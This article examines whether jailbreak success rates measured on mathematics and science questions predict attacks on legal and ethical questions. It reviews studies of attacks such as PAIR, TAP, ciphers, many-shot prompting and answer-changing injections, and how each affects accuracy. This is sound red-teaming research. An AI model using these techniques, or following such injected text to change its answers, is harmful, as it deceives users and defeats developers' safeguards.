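# Transfer of jailbreak attack success rates across task domains in language models

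## Jailbreaks, success rates and task domains

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Developers train most models they release to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. Businesses that build products on a model usually add their own written instructions. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model do what its training or instructions forbid. Researchers who test jailbreaks report an attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked questions, that they score as successful under a stated rule.

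Some of the most careful tests use mathematics or multiple-choice science questions, where the tester can compare the model's answer with a key. People also ask language models questions that have no key, such as whether a court should allow an appeal, whether a promise is still binding, or how hard to push in a negotiation. An attack's success rate on questions with a key may or may not predict the same attack's effect on questions without one, and this depends largely on what the rate measures.

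### What a success rate counts

Suppose a tester takes 50 requests that a model refuses, rewrites each as a jailbreak, and sends each rewritten request four times, for a total of 200 attempts. A judge (the person, classifier or language model that decides whether an attack succeeded) marks 30 of the 200 replies as successes, and those 30 come from 20 different requests. The attack success rate (ASR) is 15% (30/200) per attempt, but 40% (20/50) per request if a request counts as a success when at least one of its four attempts succeeds.

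Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, describe the count by request as a common one and work out how it grows with persistence. If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

An attack that works 1% of the time therefore reaches about 60% in 90 attempts without improving. The formula may not fit attacks that adapt to earlier replies, or sets of requests that differ in difficulty. Nguyen and colleagues also tested persistence without a jailbreak, sending 50 harmful requests in their original wording 100 times each to Llama 2, a small open model. With a language model as judge, half of the requests counted as successes, though the same requests had scored zero on Llama 2 in the main benchmark.

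*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of a probability that depends on the rule for success, the population of goals that the tested ones represent, and conditions such as the attacker's access and resources. If any of these changes, the ASR estimates a different probability. Errors by the judge will also shift the ASR, even if the model stays the same. Moving from mathematics to ethics changes the population of goals and nearly always changes the rule for success.

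### Getting an answer and changing an answer

What counts as success depends on the attacker's goal. In a refusal bypass, the attacker wants the model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. In an answer-changing attack, the attacker wants the model to give a different answer to a permitted question.

Most writing on jailbreaks treats them as ways to bypass refusals. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives an early formal definition. An attacker takes a prompt for behaviour that the model was trained to avoid, submits a modified version, and succeeds if the model gives an on-topic response to the original prompt. Wei and colleagues classified outcomes as refusals, on-topic responses or unclear cases, and did not score accuracy. They also distinguished jailbreaks, which they said elicit an unsafe capability, from the adversarial examples studied in older research, which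 cause a model to make errors.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) draws a similar line in its taxonomy of attacks. It defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's own user that aims to get around restrictions on the model's output, and lists it under "misuse enablement". It uses "integrity violation" for an attack that makes a system perform badly at its intended task and produce what the attacker wants. If a jailbreak is any input that makes a model break its training or its instructions, both kinds of attack are jailbreaks. For example, a model told to ignore a passage breaks its instructions when it takes its answer from that passage.

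In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave two of OpenAI's reasoning models addition, multiplication and competition problems and told them to ignore a marked section of the input, which the attacker filled. Depending on the run, the attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. The paper also includes a set of misuse requests, for which an attack instead succeeds if the reply violates the content policy.

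A rate for one goal gives no direct information about the other. Imagine a model that someone has trained to refuse arithmetic, and an attack that gets it to answer 95 sums out of 100. The ASR for refusal bypass is 95%. All 95 answers may be right, or none, and nobody has tried to make the model give a particular wrong one. Now imagine a model that does sums freely and an attack that makes it add one to the result in 40 cases out of 100. There the ASR for answer-changing is 40%, and there was no refusal to bypass. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, who tested refusal bypass on mathematics, accordingly report how often the model answers at all separately from how often its answers are correct. (The tax of their title is the fraction of normal accuracy that a model loses when it answers under a jailbreak.)

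The distinction between bypassing a refusal and changing an answer matters a great deal for ethics and law, because models are permitted to discuss most contested questions in these fields. For example, a model will usually discuss whether an appeal should succeed without any jailbreak. An attacker would want to change the model's verdict, and the rate at which jailbreaks bypass refusals on mathematics questions doesn't measure that. The experiments in which Zaremba and colleagues turned a correct sum into a wrong one are closer to this kind of attack.

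### Three kinds of transfer

An attack that works once may also work on another model, another prompt on the same topic, or another kind of task. NIST has terms for two of these cases. It calls an attack transferable if it affects models beyond the one on which the attacker found it, and universal if it affects a model across a range of separate queries.

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) optimised a single piece of text against two open models over 25 harmful requests, then tested whether it transferred to 388 test requests and to models not used in the optimisation. The attack often transferred, but its reliability varied between requests.

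A task domain is a class of questions that share subject matter and a way of checking answers, such as arithmetic or legal reasoning. Transfer across domains is the degree to which an attack's success in one domain predicts its success in another, with the model and the attack budget held fixed. Someone who uses an attack's success in mathematics to predict its success in ethics is relying on this kind of transfer. In the experiment by Zou and colleagues, all 388 requests were for something harmful, and each was scored by whether the model complied. An attack could succeed on all of them without changing any of the model's answers to arithmetic or legal questions.

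Holding the model and the attempt budget fixed keeps their effects out of the comparison between domains. If a tester attacks one model on algebra and a different model on contract law, a gap between the two success rates could come from the models. If the algebra questions got 90 attempts each and the contract questions got one, the extra attempts alone could produce a gap of nearly 60 points.

### How far a tester can check an answer

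A task is verifiable if a tester can check its answers against an accepted key or by a reliable procedure. A question is contested if informed people disagree on it and no accepted procedure settles the answer. Much of what people ask language models falls between these two extremes.

Research on training has had to think about this range in some detail, because a developer who wants to reward correct answers automatically must know which answers a program can check. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) makes a plain two-way cut: a task is verifiable if there is a definitive ground truth to measure against, and non-verifiable if the criteria are subjective, as with aesthetics. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists five checkable areas with their tools:

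- mathematics, by symbolic algebra or proof software
- code, by running tests
- formal logic, by proof checking
- factual questions, by looking the answer up in a database
- games, by who won

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes ethical deliberation and commonsense reasoning among the tasks that have no ground truth for checking answers mechanically.

Two categories are too few to describe tasks in the middle of the range. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses three. In a fully verifiable task, the question alone determines the answer, though the paper notes that the answer may still be too hard for anyone to compute. Chess is an example. In an ideally verifiable task, a checker could confirm an answer if given some further information, much as a reader can confirm a proof he could not have found. Unverifiable tasks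 have no efficient check.

Six examples, in rough order from verifiable to contested:

| Question | What a tester can check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| A long multiplication | The whole answer, by recalculating | Nothing |
| A multiple-choice question from a bar exam | The choice, against the examiners' key | Now and then, whether the key is right |
| The best move in a chess position | Simple endgames exactly; other positions by computer analysis or by the result of play | The true value of most complicated positions |
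| What to offer in a negotiation | The price, and whether the parties signed | Whether another offer would have done better, and what the deal was worth to each side |
| Whether a disputed appeal should succeed | The facts, the citations and, later, the court's ruling | Whether the ruling was right |
| A moral dilemma | The facts assumed and the consistency of the reasoning | The verdict |

The order is debatable in places, and the negotiation and the appeal could swap depending on how much of the deal is about money. The important difference is between a hard question and a contested one. Two grandmasters may disagree about a position, but enough computation would settle the question. An appeal court settles its case by authority, which ends the dispute between the parties but doesn't show that a dissenting judge was mistaken, and a later court may side with her.

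Law appears near both the top and the bottom of the table, so a question's subject does not determine its place on the range. A tester can measure the effect of subject by comparing algebra with bar-exam questions, which both have answer keys, and the effect of the answer key by comparing bar-exam questions with disputed appeals, which have none. Going straight from algebra to moral dilemmas changes both factors, so the tester cannot tell which one caused a difference in success rate.

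Even for the most verifiable tasks, a check may cover less than it seems to. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that code can pass its tests and still be wrong. More generally, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that automatic rewards usually capture only a narrow notion of quality.

### Why researchers test on mathematics, and what they may infer

Nikolić and colleagues chose mathematics and multiple-choice biology for two reasons. Jailbreak tests usually ask for something dangerous, and judging the quality of a dangerous answer takes expertise. These tests also usually lack a baseline, because without a version of the model that never learned to refuse, nobody knows how good its answer would have been. Questions with known answers avoid both problems. Models do not normally refuse math problems, however, so Nikolić and colleagues had to create the refusals,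 either by instructing or training models to decline a harmless topic (pseudo-alignment) or by rewording math problems to sound harmful.

Zaremba and colleagues were drawn to mathematics tasks because they could test an attack's success simply by checking whether the model wrote 42. For misuse requests, even human evaluators often struggled to agree on whether an attack had succeeded. If a request is for help with plagiarism, for instance, it can be unclear whether the reply offers general information or enough detail to act on. The researchers compare the problem to a legal system, in which one body writes the law and judges apply it. Their mathematics experiments test whether a model reliably applies a clear rule under attack. They leave to other research what should happen when the rule itself is unclear, as it tends to be for contested questions.

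Someone who wants to carry a result from mathematics over to ethics or law is relying on an inference of this form:

1. The attack works on mathematics.
2. The same weakness operates in ethics or law.
3. Therefore the attack works in ethics or law.

Experiments can establish the claim about mathematics directly. They need a success rule fixed in advance, a stated number of attempts, and a control run without the attack, since models also make arithmetic mistakes without one. The attack must also have the same goal as the attacks that cause concern in ethics or law. An attack that bypasses refusals on algebra problems is poor support for conclusions about attacks that change a model's verdicts, even if the measurements are accurate.

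A more precise attack success rate (ASR) on mathematics would not help show that domains share a weakness, because different faults could produce the same ASR. Suppose a model answers 13 instead of 12. It may have followed an instruction it had been told to ignore, a fault that is unrelated to numbers and could easily appear in a legal question. Or a long, distracting input may have caused an error in the calculation, in which case the fault may be limited to calculation. To distinguish the two, researchers can look inside the model for the mechanism, or repair the fault on mathematics and test whether the attack on legal questions then fails too.

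Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if nothing else about ethics or law alters the result. There are reasons to doubt this, because other features of these domains could make attacks either more or less likely to succeed. A model attacked on a sum can recalculate and catch the error, but it has no such check on a moral dilemma, which might make its verdict easier to change. However, the model may also set out both sides of a dilemma without giving a verdict, which leaves the attacker no answer to overturn.

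Chouldechova and colleagues use a clinical trial to explain why generalizing from a measured success rate needs its own evidence. The survival rate in a trial describes the patients in it, and a claim about patients in general is an inference from that rate. Trial patients are meant to resemble patients outside the trial, but mathematics problems are not a sample of ethical or legal questions. Direct evidence about ethical and legal questions therefore has to come from running the attack on them, with a rule for judging success that does not depend on an answer key.

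## How jailbreaks affect the accuracy of answers

An attack can get past a model's refusal and still produce a wrong answer. Testers will notice the error on a mathematics problem because they have an answer key, but they could easily miss it on a legal or ethical question. So before applying a success rate from mathematics to another subject, it helps to know how much the attack reduces accuracy and whether that reduction varies by subject.

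Two studies used answer keys to measure how much accuracy models lose when jailbroken. Nikolić and colleagues tested models from 2024 and found that some attacks removed most of a model's ability at mathematics while others had little effect. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models from Anthropic, where they work, and found that the most capable ones lost little accuracy. The findings differ on whether more capable models lose less, which may well be due to the attacks and models each study used.

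### Making a model refuse harmless questions

Nikolić and colleagues used 1,000 multiple-choice biosecurity questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test of weapons-related knowledge, and 1,000 grade-school math word problems from GSM8K. For harder problems, they used MATH, which contains competition questions at five levels of difficulty. WMDP mostly tests a model's recall, while the math sets test whether it can complete several steps without an error.

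Models normally answer all of these, so the researchers had to create refusals, which they did in three ways.

The simplest way to make a model refuse was an instruction in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before the user's messages. The instruction told the model to refuse questions on one topic, and the attacks were not allowed to remove it. It worked unevenly across three sizes of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. The version with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) refused 99.6% of GSM8K problems, but the 8-billion version refused only 69.5% and the 405-billion version 78.3%. Since the 8-billion version answered about 30% of the problems without any attack, an attack success rate (ASR) of 30% on it would not show that an attack had worked.

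The second way was fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. The researchers trained the two smaller Llama models to refuse questions on a given topic, using roughly nine to ten thousand examples per topic. Both models then refused about 95% of GSM8K problems.

Either method of making the model refuse a topic could also have damaged its other abilities, so the researchers tested it on subjects it had not been made to refuse. The 8-billion-parameter model that refused mathematics scored about 84% on 1,425 humanities and social science questions, as it had before. The version that refused biology scored 87% on the easiest MATH problems after fine-tuning and 91% under the instruction, compared with 88% before. The artificial refusal seems to have been limited to the intended topic.

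The third way relied on refusals that a developer had already trained into the model. The researchers had a language model reword GSM8K problems to mention harmful things while keeping the same numbers and answers, so a problem about apples might become one about bombs. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, refused 92.8% of the reworded problems, which the researchers called EvilMath.

Rewording a problem can make it harder, because the new text may drop a detail that the solution needs or the odd setting may confuse the model. A tester would then blame the jailbreak for an error that the rewording caused. As a control, the researchers also reworded the problems to include harmless things that are just as unexpected in a mathematics problem, such as unicorns and magic potions. They called this set UnicornMath and kept an EvilMath problem only if the model had solved its UnicornMath counterpart.

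Without the UnicornMath control, a drop of about 40 points could have been mistaken for the effect of a jailbreak. Llama 3.1 405B solved 95.1% of GSM8K problems but only 52.0% of UnicornMath problems, and Claude 3.5 Haiku solved 56.5% of them. Keeping only the problems a model has already solved could slightly exaggerate the later loss of accuracy, because the model may fail some of them on a second attempt even without an attack.

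One of the problems is to work out how much more one worker earns than another after 20 shipments and several pay rises. The model solved the harmless version and refused the harmful one. Under an attack, it gave a full worked solution to the harmful version, but its answer was 7 instead of 20. It had split the shipments between different rates of pay for no good reason. A judge who looked only for a detailed, on-topic reply would have counted the attack as a success.

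### Success, utility and tax

Nikolić and colleagues define their measures as follows. Let $f$ be the refusing model, $p$ a question and $y$ its correct answer. Write $\mathcal{A}(f,p)$ for the model's reply under attack, and $\bot$ for a failure to give any answer. The success rate of the attack is the probability of getting an answer at all:

$$\text{JailSucc} = \Pr[\mathcal{A}(f,p) \neq \bot]$$

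Utility is the probability that the answer is right, among the questions that the model answered:

$$\text{JailUtil} = \Pr[\mathcal{A}(f,p) = y \mid \mathcal{A}(f,p) \neq \bot]$$

The baseline, BaseUtil, is the accuracy of the model before anyone taught it to refuse. As a formula, the jailbreak tax is then

$$\text{JTax} = \frac{\text{BaseUtil} - \text{JailUtil}}{\text{BaseUtil}}$$

For example, Llama 3.1 70B normally solves 93.9% of GSM8K problems. The costliest attack had a tax of 91%, so the accuracy that remained was

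$$0.939 \times (1 - 0.91) \approx 0.085$$

or about 8.5% of the problems that the model answered. (In the abstract, Nikolić and colleagues put the largest loss at 92%, which would leave 7.5%.) To find how many of all the attacked questions end in a correct answer, a reader has to multiply utility by the success rate. If an attack with this tax got answers to half of the problems, only about 4 in 100 would come out right.

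The paper defines a successful attack in two conflicting ways. The formula counts any answer that is not a refusal, but the accompanying text defines success on GSM8K as a numerically correct answer in the required format. Under the second definition, every successful answer would be correct, so utility would always be 100% and the tax on GSM8K would be about −6.5% for every attack. The results make sense only under the formula. *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration* (Lu, Guo and Kong, 2026) also reports ASR and jailbreak tax separately.

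Utility covers only the questions that the model answered, while the baseline covers all of them. An attack that got answers mostly to the easy questions would therefore seem to reduce accuracy less than it did. This is a particular worry for attacks that seldom work, because the researchers have only a few answers to check, and those may be unusual.

The question format also limits how large the tax can be. A model that guesses at random among four options gets 25% right. Llama 3.1 70B normally scores 79.2% on WMDP, so a drop to 25% would be a tax of about 68%. On GSM8K, where a random number is almost never right, the same total loss of ability would give a tax near 100%. An attack that did equal damage in both subjects would show a larger tax in mathematics, so the raw taxes from a multiple-choice test and an open calculation are not directly comparable.

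### Which attacks cost accuracy

The study covers eight attacks. Two undo the artificial refusal, one with a counter-instruction in the system prompt and one by retraining the model to answer. One fills the input with examples of a model complying. Two search automatically for text that makes the model more likely to comply. One translates the question into another language, and the last two, PAIR and TAP, have a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly until the target answers.

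On the 70-billion-parameter Llama model with an instruction to refuse, the counter-instruction restored normal accuracy in both biology and mathematics. The tax therefore can't be explained by damage from teaching the model to refuse, because no attack could have fully recovered damaged abilities. Retraining and the many-examples attack also preserved most of the model's accuracy. The rewriting attacks preserved far less, and PAIR caused the 91% loss on GSM8K.

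An attack's success rate did not reliably predict its tax. On GSM8K, TAP and one of the automatic searches got answers about equally often but had very different taxes, as did PAIR and retraining on WMDP. The many-examples attack left accuracy intact on WMDP even though it got answers to fewer than 20% of the questions. When models were fine-tuned to refuse, success and tax were also at most weakly correlated. For the largest Llama model on WMDP, the relationship was slightly positive, and the attacks that worked most often, such as PAIR, also had the highest taxes.

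Even within mathematics, an attack's success rate does not measure whether the model can still do mathematics after the attack. Predicting the quality of a jailbroken legal answer from that rate would also require knowing how accurate the model's mathematics answers remain, which the mathematics data could have shown.

The results on Claude 3.5 Haiku are less extreme. PAIR and TAP got it to answer over 99% of EvilMath problems, and the largest loss of accuracy from any attack was 26%. When the 70-billion-parameter Llama model was instructed to refuse mathematics, most attacks got it to answer fewer than half of the GSM8K problems. EvilMath problems involve the same calculations, so the subject is unlikely to explain the difference. The experiment varied both the model and whether its refusals were artificial or real, so both are possible causes. Either way, the success rate on mathematics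 depends partly on how the researchers made the model refuse.

Nikolić and colleagues also tested whether harder problems lead to a higher jailbreak tax. They ran attacks on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and on levels 1, 3 and 5 of MATH, where the 70-billion-parameter model's normal accuracy is 90.1%, 77.1% and 44.5% respectively. At level 5, translation and TAP each removed more than 40% of the model's accuracy, and PAIR removed more than 80%. However, the tax did not rise steadily with difficulty, and both PAIR and TAP had their highest taxes on GSM8K.

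Under PAIR, accuracy was about 8.5% on GSM8K and below 9% on the hardest MATH problems, although the model's normal scores on the two sets are nearly 50 points apart. If PAIR only made the model reason a little worse, accuracy should have stayed higher on the easy problems than on the hard ones. Very low scores on both fit an attack that often loses or changes the question, because a model that solves the wrong problem will be wrong however easy the original was. The researchers were aware of this risk and ran a version of PAIR that told the rewriting model to leave the question itself unchanged. They gave TAP the same instruction. A more direct check would be to give the rewritten problems to the original model, which has no reason to refuse them, because if it also failed, the fault would lie in the rewritten text.

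All of these models are now old. Earlier benchmarks also gave mixed results. Nikolić and colleagues note that StrongREJECT found jailbreaks lowered scores on a general knowledge test, while AgentHarm, which uses multi-step tasks, found little loss but tested only one attack.

### Smaller losses in newer models

Zhu and colleagues put science questions that the models do not refuse inside 28 different jailbreaks and measured how far accuracy fell. Nineteen hide the question in a cipher. The other nine use methods such as role-play, injected instructions and optimised strings of text. Most came from outside testers who had been attacking real products, and none needs a language model to write it. Most of the 28 do not get past current production safeguards, though they report that the strongest one did so with little loss of accuracy.

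The questions came from five multiple-choice tests:

- WMDP's biology questions
- ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols
- the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT)
- CloningScenarios, on long DNA-cloning procedures
- GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions

The researchers tested six model configurations: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.6 with its thinking effort at maximum.

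For every combination of attack, test and model, the researchers tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best score. One asks for an immediate answer, and the other nine have the model work through the question, for example by decoding it first or by criticising its own draft. The baseline without an attack was scored the same way. The researchers wanted to know what a determined attacker could get out of the model, and no single way of asking was best in more than about a fifth of cases. But taking the highest of ten scores on the same questions inflates the result somewhat by chance, especially on a small test.

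Their measure of loss has the same form as the jailbreak tax. If $\text{Acc}$ is the accuracy under a jailbreak and $\text{Acc}_0$ the accuracy without one, the relative loss is

$$1 - \frac{\text{Acc}}{\text{Acc}_0}$$

The two definitions calculate accuracy over different sets of questions. Zhu and colleagues divide by every question in the test, including those without a usable answer, whereas Nikolić and colleagues leave unanswered questions out. Suppose an attack stops a model from answering 20 out of 100 questions, chosen at random, and does not make its other answers less accurate. The tax defined by Nikolić and colleagues is then zero, but the relative loss defined by Zhu and colleagues is 20%.

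Averaged over all the attacks and tests, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy (20.4 percentage points), and Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking lost 7.7% (7.1 points). The table gives normal accuracy, mean accuracy under attack, and relative loss. The losses are calculated from the accuracies that Zhu and colleagues published.

| Test | Gain from reasoning, in points | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | Mean loss, all six configurations |
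|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 1.1 | 82.2 to 55.1 (33%) | 88.7 to 83.5 (6%) | 89.9 to 87.8 (2%) | 12.0% |
| ProtocolQA | 6.8 | 53.7 to 37.5 (30%) | 67.6 to 64.6 (4%) | 66.7 to 66.7 (0%) | 11.6% |
| VCT | 7.5 | 47.9 to 32.7 (32%) | 70.8 to 62.4 (12%) | 71.9 to 67.4 (6%) | 19.3% |
| CloningScenarios | 17.2 | 57.6 to 39.7 (31%) | 75.8 to 62.7 (17%) | 97.0 to 73.2 (25%) | 24.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.7 | 64.6 to 39.1 (39%) | 85.9 to 70.9 (17%) | 92.4 to 87.3 (6%) | 21.8% |

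Most of the 7.7% comes from CloningScenarios. On the other four tests, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking lost about 3.5% of its accuracy on average. More thinking raised its accuracy on CloningScenarios under attack from 62.7% to 73.2%, but raised its normal accuracy more, so the relative loss grew. The test is also very small. The published scores are all consistent with 33 questions, in which case each question is worth about three percentage points and 97.0% is 32 correct answers.

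The accuracy a model keeps under a jailbreak matters more to an attacker than the fraction it loses. On all five tests, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking did better under an average jailbreak than Sonnet 4.5 did with no jailbreak. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers arguing that a model is safe to release should not count on jailbreaks making it much less capable. That seems right for the models and attacks they tested.

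Much of the improvement comes from better decoding of ciphers. A model has to decode the question before it can answer, and weaker models often fail to do so. In GPQA Diamond transcripts from three of the models, successful decoding correlated strongly with correct answers ($r = 0.793$). Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, but a few ciphers were difficult for every model. For attacks without a cipher, the accuracy loss fell sharply from Haiku 4.5 to Sonnet 4 and mostly stayed below 10% in the stronger models.

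Attacks that added more text also tended to reduce accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.69 across the 28 attacks. (A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.) The pattern held both within the ciphers and within the other attacks. The loss of accuracy did not clearly depend on how unusual the added text was to the model.

### Recall and reasoning

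Mathematics and legal analysis both require several steps of reasoning, while many factual questions require only memory. If jailbreaks interfere mainly with reasoning, their effect on accuracy in hard math problems might predict their effect in legal analysis better than their effect on factual questions would.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks reduce accuracy more on tests that depend more on reasoning. To estimate this dependence, they compared a model's accuracy when it answers immediately with its best accuracy when it reasons first, both without any attack. Reasoning first added about 1 point on WMDP and about 25 on GPQA Diamond. The attacks reduced accuracy by an average of 12.0% on WMDP and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, the test that depended more on reasoning.

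The three tests in between fit the pattern less well. Accuracy fell more on CloningScenarios than on GPQA Diamond, although reasoning helps less on CloningScenarios, and it fell slightly less on ProtocolQA than on WMDP. For Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the paper reports a rank correlation of 0.90 between the gain from reasoning and the loss under attack. The p-value was 0.04, meaning a 4% chance of a correlation at least this strong if the two orderings were unrelated. For Haiku 4.5, the correlation was only 0.30.

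With only five tests, a correlation of 0.90 is weaker evidence than it sounds. Five tests can be ranked in 120 orders. One order gives a correlation of 1 and four give 0.90, so the probability of getting at least 0.90 by chance is 5 in 120. Including equally strong negative correlations doubles this to 10 in 120, or about 0.083. The p-value from this exact permutation test is twice the published one, which probably comes from an approximation that works poorly for so few items. The three models with the same correlation aren't independent confirmations, because they were all tested with the same tasks and attacks.

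The pattern is also weaker for the strongest configuration, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, where the published accuracies give a rank correlation of 0.60. Another statistical problem is that the gain from reasoning and the loss under attack both depend on the model's normal accuracy. An unusually high score without an attack increases both, and this could easily happen by chance on a test of 33 questions. Zhu and colleagues call the pattern suggestive and point out that the tests also differ in subject, length and answer format.

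They suggest that a complicated jailbreak may use up some of the capacity the model needs for reasoning, and that small errors then build up from step to step. They didn't test this, but they cite experiments by Guo, Sleight and Roger in which models could translate a cipher accurately but reasoned badly when they had to write their reasoning in it. That fits the idea that hidden text can hurt reasoning even when the model understands the question.

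This is compatible with the MATH results, where harder problems did not bring a higher tax, because difficulty and dependence on reasoning are different things. All the MATH problems need reasoning, and the levels differ in how much skill the reasoning takes. In the newer study, ProtocolQA was the hardest test by normal accuracy, with an average of 63.4% across the six configurations, but it had the smallest loss. Neither study found that difficulty by itself predicts the loss of accuracy. The newer one adds weak evidence that questions which need step-by-step work lose more accuracy than questions which need only recall, at least when the attack is long or in cipher.

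### Why larger Llama models did not lose less

Nikolić and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy caused by jailbreaks was about as large in the 70- and 405-billion-parameter Llama models as in the 8-billion-parameter one. Zhu and colleagues found that the loss fell steeply as models became more capable. Both findings could be correct, because the studies used different attacks.

In the earlier study, the largest losses in accuracy came from attacks in which another model rewrites the request, such as PAIR and TAP. If the rewriting changes a number or drops a condition, a more capable model cannot recover the original problem, so it will solve the altered one more reliably and still get the wrong answer. Most attacks in the later study were ciphers, which keep the whole question but make it hard to read, and a more capable model can read more of them. The later study included no attacks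 that need a language model to write them.

Attacks that leave the question readable have mostly had little effect on accuracy. Zhu and colleagues found that adding an optimised string of text caused almost no loss of accuracy at any level of capability, including in Haiku 4.5. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) tested such strings on two small Llama models that can stop computing at an early layer, using questions from six multiple-choice tests. Accuracy stayed largely stable, except on one set of easy science questions with the older model. Both models are far weaker than any Claude model Zhu and colleagues tested, so low capability does not by itself lead to a large loss of accuracy. Retraining also leaves the question unchanged, and *Attack via Overfitting* (2025) reports that models retrained to stop refusing kept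 roughly their usual scores on a general knowledge test, a writing test and GSM8K.

The range of models tested may matter as much as the attacks. Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest model in the earlier comparison of sizes, scored 82.8% on WMDP's biology questions, and Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the later study, scored 82.2%. The scores are only roughly comparable, because Haiku's came from the best of ten ways of asking. Still, all the Llama models may have been too weak to show the improvement that Zhu and colleagues saw from Sonnet 4 upwards. If so, the earlier study's finding that size made no difference holds for the range of models it tested, but not for all models.

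The ten ways of asking could also explain some of the gap. In the newer study, the weaker models often did best when they answered directly, while Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking most often did best when told to decode the question first. Keeping the best score therefore favors strong models, which can follow helpful instructions that weak ones cannot use. Nikolić and colleagues did not search for the best way to ask in a comparable way.

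An experiment to settle whether better models lose less accuracy under jailbreaks would run the same rewriting attacks and ciphers on both sets of models, with the same definition of accuracy and number of attempts. The closest so far is the EvilMath test, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku's largest loss in accuracy was 26%, compared with 91% for Llama 3.1 70B on GSM8K. But the problems, refusals and baselines all differed, so the comparison cannot show that Haiku lost less because it is the better model.

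Whether an attack rewrites the question may be the most useful distinction for transfer across domains. An attack that leaves the wording alone is unlikely to reduce accuracy in any subject, as long as the model still attends to the question. Rewriting the question could reduce accuracy wherever details matter, as they often do in law. Changing a date or omitting a party's prior knowledge can reverse the answer to a contract question, just as a wrong number changes the result of a sum. Neither study tested legal questions under attack, so this is a prediction.

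### Longer tasks with tools

Zhu and colleagues also ran a preliminary test in which the model worked as an agent that could search, hand parts of the job to copies of itself and then write a final answer. The 30 tasks were open-ended biology problems from an internal Anthropic benchmark. The researchers used a version of Opus 4.6 trained without refusals and tried nine jailbreaks, five of them ciphers.

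Without a jailbreak, the agent scored 58.6%. The jailbreaks reduced that score by an average of 40.0%, to about 35%. On the five multiple-choice tests, all 28 attacks had reduced the ordinary Opus 4.6's score by about 11% on average. One simple cipher reduced the agent's score by only 1.7%, but an attack that uses many examples reduced it by 75.6%. Nikolić and colleagues had found that attacks of this kind did little harm to accuracy on single questions. An attack's effect on short questions may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on long tasks, even in the same subject.

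There are good reasons not to rely on the 40% figure. At first, the agent decoded its instructions once and then worked in plain text, which an outside monitor could have read. The researchers wanted it to use the cipher throughout, but it did so in only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns, depending on the cipher. One attack that uses no cipher did badly because its added text displaced the task instructions, which the researchers do not regard as a loss of ability. A skilled attacker might also find versions that reduce performance much less. The test suggests that small losses on single questions can become large ones when a model must take many steps, but nine attacks on 30 tasks are too few to show how large.

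### Answers that a key cannot check

Apart from that small agent test, every result in the two studies comes from questions whose answers are letters or numbers. Such questions don't reveal some of the ways a lawyer's memo or a negotiating plan can go wrong, such as reaching a sensible conclusion from a misread case or leaving out the most important objection. The formula for the tax can't be used to measure these errors because it needs a correct answer $y$ for every question, and nobody can supply one for a contested question.

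Legal questions with an answer key would be easy to add. A researcher could teach a model to refuse contract law, attack it, and score its answers to multiple-choice bar exam questions. Comparing the tax there with the tax on GSM8K would show whether the same attacks damage legal reasoning as much as arithmetic, provided that the comparison accounted for lucky guesses. Nikolić and colleagues gave their models 1,425 humanities and social science questions, but only to check that the artificial refusal had done no harm. They did not test any attacks on those questions.

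Zhu and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own work. They tested harmless biology questions as a stand-in for harmful ones, and they list as a limitation the assumption that losses in accuracy carry over from one to the other. They are assuming transfer even though the subject stays the same and the answers can be checked against a key.

The two studies also leave out attacks that aim at a particular wrong answer. In one example, a jailbreak led a model to answer 7 instead of 20, but the attack was not meant to produce a 7. Another attacker might want a model to side with the landlord in a disputed eviction, and to argue for that verdict well. An attack with no jailbreak tax would suit this attacker best, because the argument would be as good as the model could make it and would contain no clumsy mistakes to warn readers.

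## How longer reasoning affects attacks on clear and ambiguous tasks

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers call the computation for these steps inference-time compute, and developers can usually set how much a model uses. Extra reasoning could protect a model under attack by giving it more chances to recheck a result or apply an instruction to ignore part of the input.

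Zaremba and colleagues tested how longer reasoning affects attacks that aim at a particular wrong answer, which the studies of the jailbreak tax left out, and attacks that seek forbidden help. More reasoning usually stopped attacks on arithmetic, but an adaptive automated attacker kept succeeding on misuse requests at every level of reasoning. The researchers attribute the difference to misuse requests often lacking the clear rule for success that arithmetic has. If they are right, attack success rates on arithmetic could be a poor guide to those on ethics and law, where the rules are often unclear too.

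### How the researchers varied reasoning and attack effort

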